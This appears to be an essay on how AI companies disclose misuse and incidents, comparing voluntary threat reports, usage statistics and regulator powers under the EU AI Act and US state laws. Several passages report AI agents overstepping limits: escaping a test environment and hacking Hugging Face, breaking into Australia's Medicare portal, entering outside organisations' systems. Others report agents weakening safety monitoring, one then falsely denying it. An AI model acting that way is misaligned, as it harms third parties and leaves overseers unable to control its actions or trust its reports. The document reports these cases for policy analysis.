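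Many security researchers were unconvinced and complained mainly that Anthropic had published no technical indicators. Security firms usually publish these so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, argued that existing defences would probably catch the openly available hacking tools the group had used, and suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to stop people from pointing this out. The news site BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic did not answer its request for technical details.

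Anthropic says it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so those who most urgently needed the information may have received it privately. Other possible victims did not have that help, and the complaint still seems justified in their case.

However, indicators would not have shown how much of the work Claude did, which was the most important question. They could confirm that a break-in happened and perhaps connect it to a known group, but the evidence of Claude's share of the work is in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers might have doubted the first figure, but only Anthropic could provide the right one.

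### The missing denominator

None of these reports gives a rate of misuse. Suppose a company describes 20 malicious networks one year and 30 the next. Misuse may have grown by half, or the company may have hired more investigators and found a larger share of the same misuse. It may also have found the same number of networks in both years and written about more of them.

To choose between these explanations, a reader would need to know how many cases the company opened, how many it confirmed and how many it left out of its reports. The company has those figures. Publishing them would show whether a change in the reports came from what investigators found or from what the company chose to publish. Even full disclosure would not show the true rate of malicious use, because the company does not know how many malicious users it missed.

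OpenAI's totals are hard to compare even with each other. The 40 networks it had reported by October 2025 include hackers and scammers. A year later, it counted 30 covert influence operations over two and a half years, a total that excludes hackers and scammers. Neither total measures how many people were involved or how much they used ChatGPT.

OpenAI has published one figure that looks like a rate, an October 2025 estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. This doesn't show how many scams there were, since the ratio would be the same for 3,000 checks and 1,000 scams as for 3 million and 1 million. It also depends on how many scammers OpenAI recognises, and counting those it misses would lower the ratio. The words "up to" leave open how much lower the usual figure is.

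The lack of a common format makes comparisons between companies even harder. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message spreads and so can't be used to rate computer break-ins. In autumn 2025, OpenAI found no new offensive capabilities among the hackers it had banned, Google announced a new phase of AI-enabled malware, and Anthropic described an attack that Claude had largely carried out itself. All three could be right, since each company saw different attackers and asked a different question. The findings may also differ because one company had better detection or a lower threshold for calling something new.

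Attackers also move between different companies' models. The Chinese-language users OpenAI banned for phishing had asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not tell whether they did.

### The data centre report

In June 2026 OpenAI published a case in which it had a commercial interest. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China. The first produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. The second criticised American tariffs and was connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI needs data centres to run its models, so opposition to building them works against its business.

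The campaigns had hardly any effect. OpenAI found no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity and gave the tariff campaign the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI still considered the targeting significant because Chinese operators were testing messages against AI infrastructure, which the company called a foundation of American technological leadership.

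Some of the press was sceptical. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* adds in its headline that the operation "achieved basically nothing". The headline of SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* attributes to OpenAI roughly the opposite of what it found, though the article points out that data centres already had a bad reputation in the United States. The main danger of such a report is that this misreading can make people who worry about their electricity bills look like dupes of a foreign government, even though OpenAI called the debate legitimate and many of the concerns sincere.

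There is no good reason to think that OpenAI invented or distorted the case. It published the evidence that the campaigns had failed, which a company producing propaganda would have played down. OpenAI also notes that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant had earlier identified similar Chinese campaigns against rare-earth companies that threatened China's hold on the market.

It is unclear how OpenAI chooses which campaigns to report. It gave two failed campaigns a report of their own, and outsiders don't know how many equally weak campaigns on other subjects it never reported. If it had also caught someone covertly promoting data centres, readers would know only if OpenAI had decided to tell them.

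### The case for discretion

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Attackers follow public discussion of how to spot them. After months of online talk about the long dash as a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave the dashes out, or appears to have removed them by hand. A detailed account of how OpenAI connects accounts would help such networks far more than knowing about the dashes. Early publication can also warn suspects while the police or another company is still watching them, and a mistaken attribution can harm innocent people. The Burke Institute's website, for example, listed real academics who had no part in it.

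Secrecy also hurts defenders, because they use each other's published findings. OpenAI, for example, used research published by the security firms Trellix, Proofpoint and Volexity to make sense of accounts on its own service, and it thanked Anthropic for the "timely and detailed reporting" that had exposed a returning offender.

Companies have a strong argument for withholding detection methods, details of open investigations and the identities of people whose role is uncertain. The argument is less clear for indicators such as web domains. Attackers can abandon a domain once they see it published, but sharing indicators privately helps only the organisations that receive them. The argument is weakest for yearly totals, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of influence operations that OpenAI confirmed in a year, or from the share of those operations it chose to publish.

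## Can voluntary publication replace a regulator's power to demand data?

Outsiders will learn those yearly totals only if OpenAI chooses to publish them or an authority can demand them. The large AI companies accept that the law should require some disclosure, but they disagree about which authority should be in charge.

### What the companies have said

Anthropic, which publishes more than most AI companies, endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. The law requires developers of the most capable "frontier" models to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but argued that competition could push developers to disclose less if the law didn't require disclosure. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary publication.

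In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat AI developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI wanted to avoid a different set of rules in every state. Its proposal would have replaced California's oversight with another authority's, not with OpenAI's own reports, although a federal agreement would itself have been voluntary.

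Google signed the EU code in 2025 while warning that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too.

The companies don't claim in any of these statements that publishing data makes regulator access unnecessary. That idea comes mainly from critics, some of whom warn of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information instead of making real changes. But the companies' support for reporting laws doesn't show that they would accept a regulator's right to usage data. SB 53 covers safety practices and rare, grave incidents, so a company can support it and still oppose giving officials statistics on ordinary use.

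### Why leave it to the companies?

Companies can act before governments do. OpenAI published its first threat report two and a half years before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Companies also know their own systems and can change what they measure as soon as people start using a model in a new way.

Privacy is another reason for caution, since a government that could demand any conversation could use that power for extensive surveillance. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most of the disclosures they want would not endanger privacy, but they make an exception for detailed usage data. Aggregate figures raise far less concern, whether companies publish them or give them to a regulator.

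Governments may also lack the staff to use the data they receive. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that only 40 of the 140 people at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In October 2026 the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Mandatory reporting can also be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee compliance either. Studies suggest that many vaccine reactions go unreported even where reporting is compulsory.

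These are good reasons not to send regulators a constant stream of raw data, but weaker reasons to deny them the right to ask questions, because even a small office can ask for a few important figures.

### Why compel them?

Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach but doesn't endorse any particular law. It cites the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers scored an average of 15% for disclosing their models' downstream impact, the lowest average in any area.

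Their main proposal for the period after release is a government system for reporting harmful events, which would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Such a system can pick up harms that nobody thought to ask about, and officials can warn one developer about a flaw that another has found. Voluntary publication can also warn other developers, but only if the developer that finds the flaw decides to share it.

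Users' reports matter because companies miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 publicly known AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of them. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings.

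The 5% figure almost certainly understates how much companies detect, because a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly may never enter a public database. The study also relied on automated keyword searches and excluded malicious misuse, so it doesn't measure how well OpenAI catches hackers. But it shows that outsiders find many failures that a company's own reports might never mention. The EU's AI Office can now draw on such outsiders. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on other companies' models.

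### What the law lets authorities demand

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulator access. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model through an API or the source code. Article 93 lets it request measures to reduce a risk, including restricting or withdrawing the model. Companies that give misleading information or refuse to answer can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

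*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a panel of outside experts advising the Commission can vote by simple majority to issue an alert about a model, which allows the AI Office to use its powers.

The AI Office can demand usage data only when it is relevant to the Act. It can ask for the number of registered users, because that is one criterion for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose, so the office could probably lawfully ask how often people misuse a model. The Act's detailed rules on post-market monitoring apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and not to every general-purpose model.

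Separately, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. For high-risk systems, the deadlines range from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other incidents. Both rules require the company to report the incident, but not the pattern of use around it.

American state laws work in a similar way:

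- **California:** SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.
- **New York:** The RAISE Act uses the same definition as California but sets a deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
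- **Illinois:** SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These incident duties don't entitle state officials to statistics on ordinary use. State attorneys general can subpoena records when investigating a possible breach of the law, but they need grounds to open an investigation.

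### When voluntary documents were not enough

After security incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations.

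The AI Office had already sent a general round of requests to model developers on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Asking how a company monitors use is different from asking for its usage data, but the office may learn from the answers which data to request next.

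Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The companies may have a legal defence because the AI Act exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

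The AI Office has therefore already used its power to demand answers that companies had not given voluntarily. Nobody outside the Office and the companies yet knows whether those answers contain anything important that the companies had held back.

### Comparing the three sources of information

The table compares what each source can provide. The last column describes an authority with the EU's powers and enough staff to use them.

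| | Usage statistics | Threat reports | Regulator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Good for common uses; miss rare ones and often business customers | Only cases the company detected and chose to publish | Any relevant record the company holds, but nothing it failed to record |
| Timeliness | Usually months after the conversations | When the company decides to publish | Deadlines of hours or days for some incidents; investigations can take months |
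| Comparability | Each company uses its own categories | No common format or measure of severity | An authority can set a common format, though legal definitions still differ |
| Verification | Outsiders can recalculate percentages but not read the conversations | Outsiders can check websites and articles, but not company logs | Officials can request records and test the model |
| Follow-up questions | The company may decline | The company may decline | The company must answer lawful questions |
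| Power to act | None, apart from publicity | The company closes accounts; other defenders can block the attackers | Fines, required changes and limits on a model's sale |

Voluntary publication has some advantages over regulator access. Anyone can read published usage statistics, while a company's answers to a regulator may stay confidential for years. A threat report can also help a bank block a malicious website long before an official investigation ends.

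### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

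OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the nearly three months between the breach and the email. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 days. It knew for the next 29 days, and a duty to notify the victim within 72 hours would have removed almost all of that delay. The government was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email, which suggests that Australia also needed a better place to receive such warnings.

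Usage statistics and threat reports were unlikely to reveal the breach, because both cover outside users and this was OpenAI's own agent. The incident laws might not have covered it either. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so the breach probably falls outside SB 53's definition of an incident unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a dangerous way. The EU's definition also focuses on harm that has already happened. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI field has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, which other high-risk industries study routinely. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable harms so that officials don't receive more reports than they can handle, but a list that leaves out this breach seems too narrow.

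### OpenAI's other agent incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In two more recent cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said publicly that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

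This is voluntary publication at its best, because the cases embarrass OpenAI and help other developers look for the same problem. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported break-ins by their models. As with the threat reports, readers don't know how many cases OpenAI left out, but a regulator could ask for the full list.

### Users at risk of suicide

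In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that came to roughly 1.2 million people. The company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and that its estimates might change as its methods improved. It also said that a new version of its model responded as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%.

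OpenAI published an uncomfortable figure that outsiders could not have calculated. Public pressure may have played a part, because two months earlier the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

The estimate leaves out much of what a health authority would want to know, including how many of these users were children, how many received a harmful reply, and whether the same people appeared each week. The 91% comes from deliberately difficult tests, so nobody can use it to work out how many of the 1.2 million got a bad answer. A regulator could request those figures and have independent clinicians check a sample of anonymised conversations. It could also ask for the same measurement every quarter, which would show whether the new model had helped.

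### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported afterwards that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about violence, and that employees had discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for referral to the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting and later told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now refer such an account.

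Better statistics would not have prevented this. Usage statistics leave out such rare cases, and a threat report published months later can't warn a school. Regulator access to usage data would probably not have helped in time either, unless officials were reading individual conversations, which would drastically intrude on the privacy of millions of innocent people. A lower threshold for telling the police, set by OpenAI or by law, could have made a difference.

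Lowering the threshold for police referrals would lead companies to report more harmless people, because many people write violent stories or say things in anger that they don't mean. If a company refers 1,000 people and one of them is dangerous, the police will have investigated 999 who were not. A regulator can help by finding out where each company sets its threshold, how many accounts come close to it and how many referrals are justified. Without these figures, legislators would largely have to guess where to set a threshold.

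### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies now let independent specialists see information that they don't publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't establish whether a company is safe, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose audits at four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI companies and stand to gain from more audits, though the argument doesn't depend on who does the auditing.

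Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

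Unlike readers of a published report, such evaluators can ask a follow-up question the same day, compare a claim with internal records and notice what a report has left out. They may also have more technical skill than a new government office. This makes them a much better check on confidential matters than publication alone.

Their access still depends on an agreement with the company they are examining. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An evaluator whose agreement covers dangerous model behaviour may have no right to study how children use the product. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the company and, within the agreed limits, the public, but it can't fine the company or order changes to the model. Illinois's audits will make part of this arrangement compulsory from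 2028, when large developers will have to undergo an outside examination.
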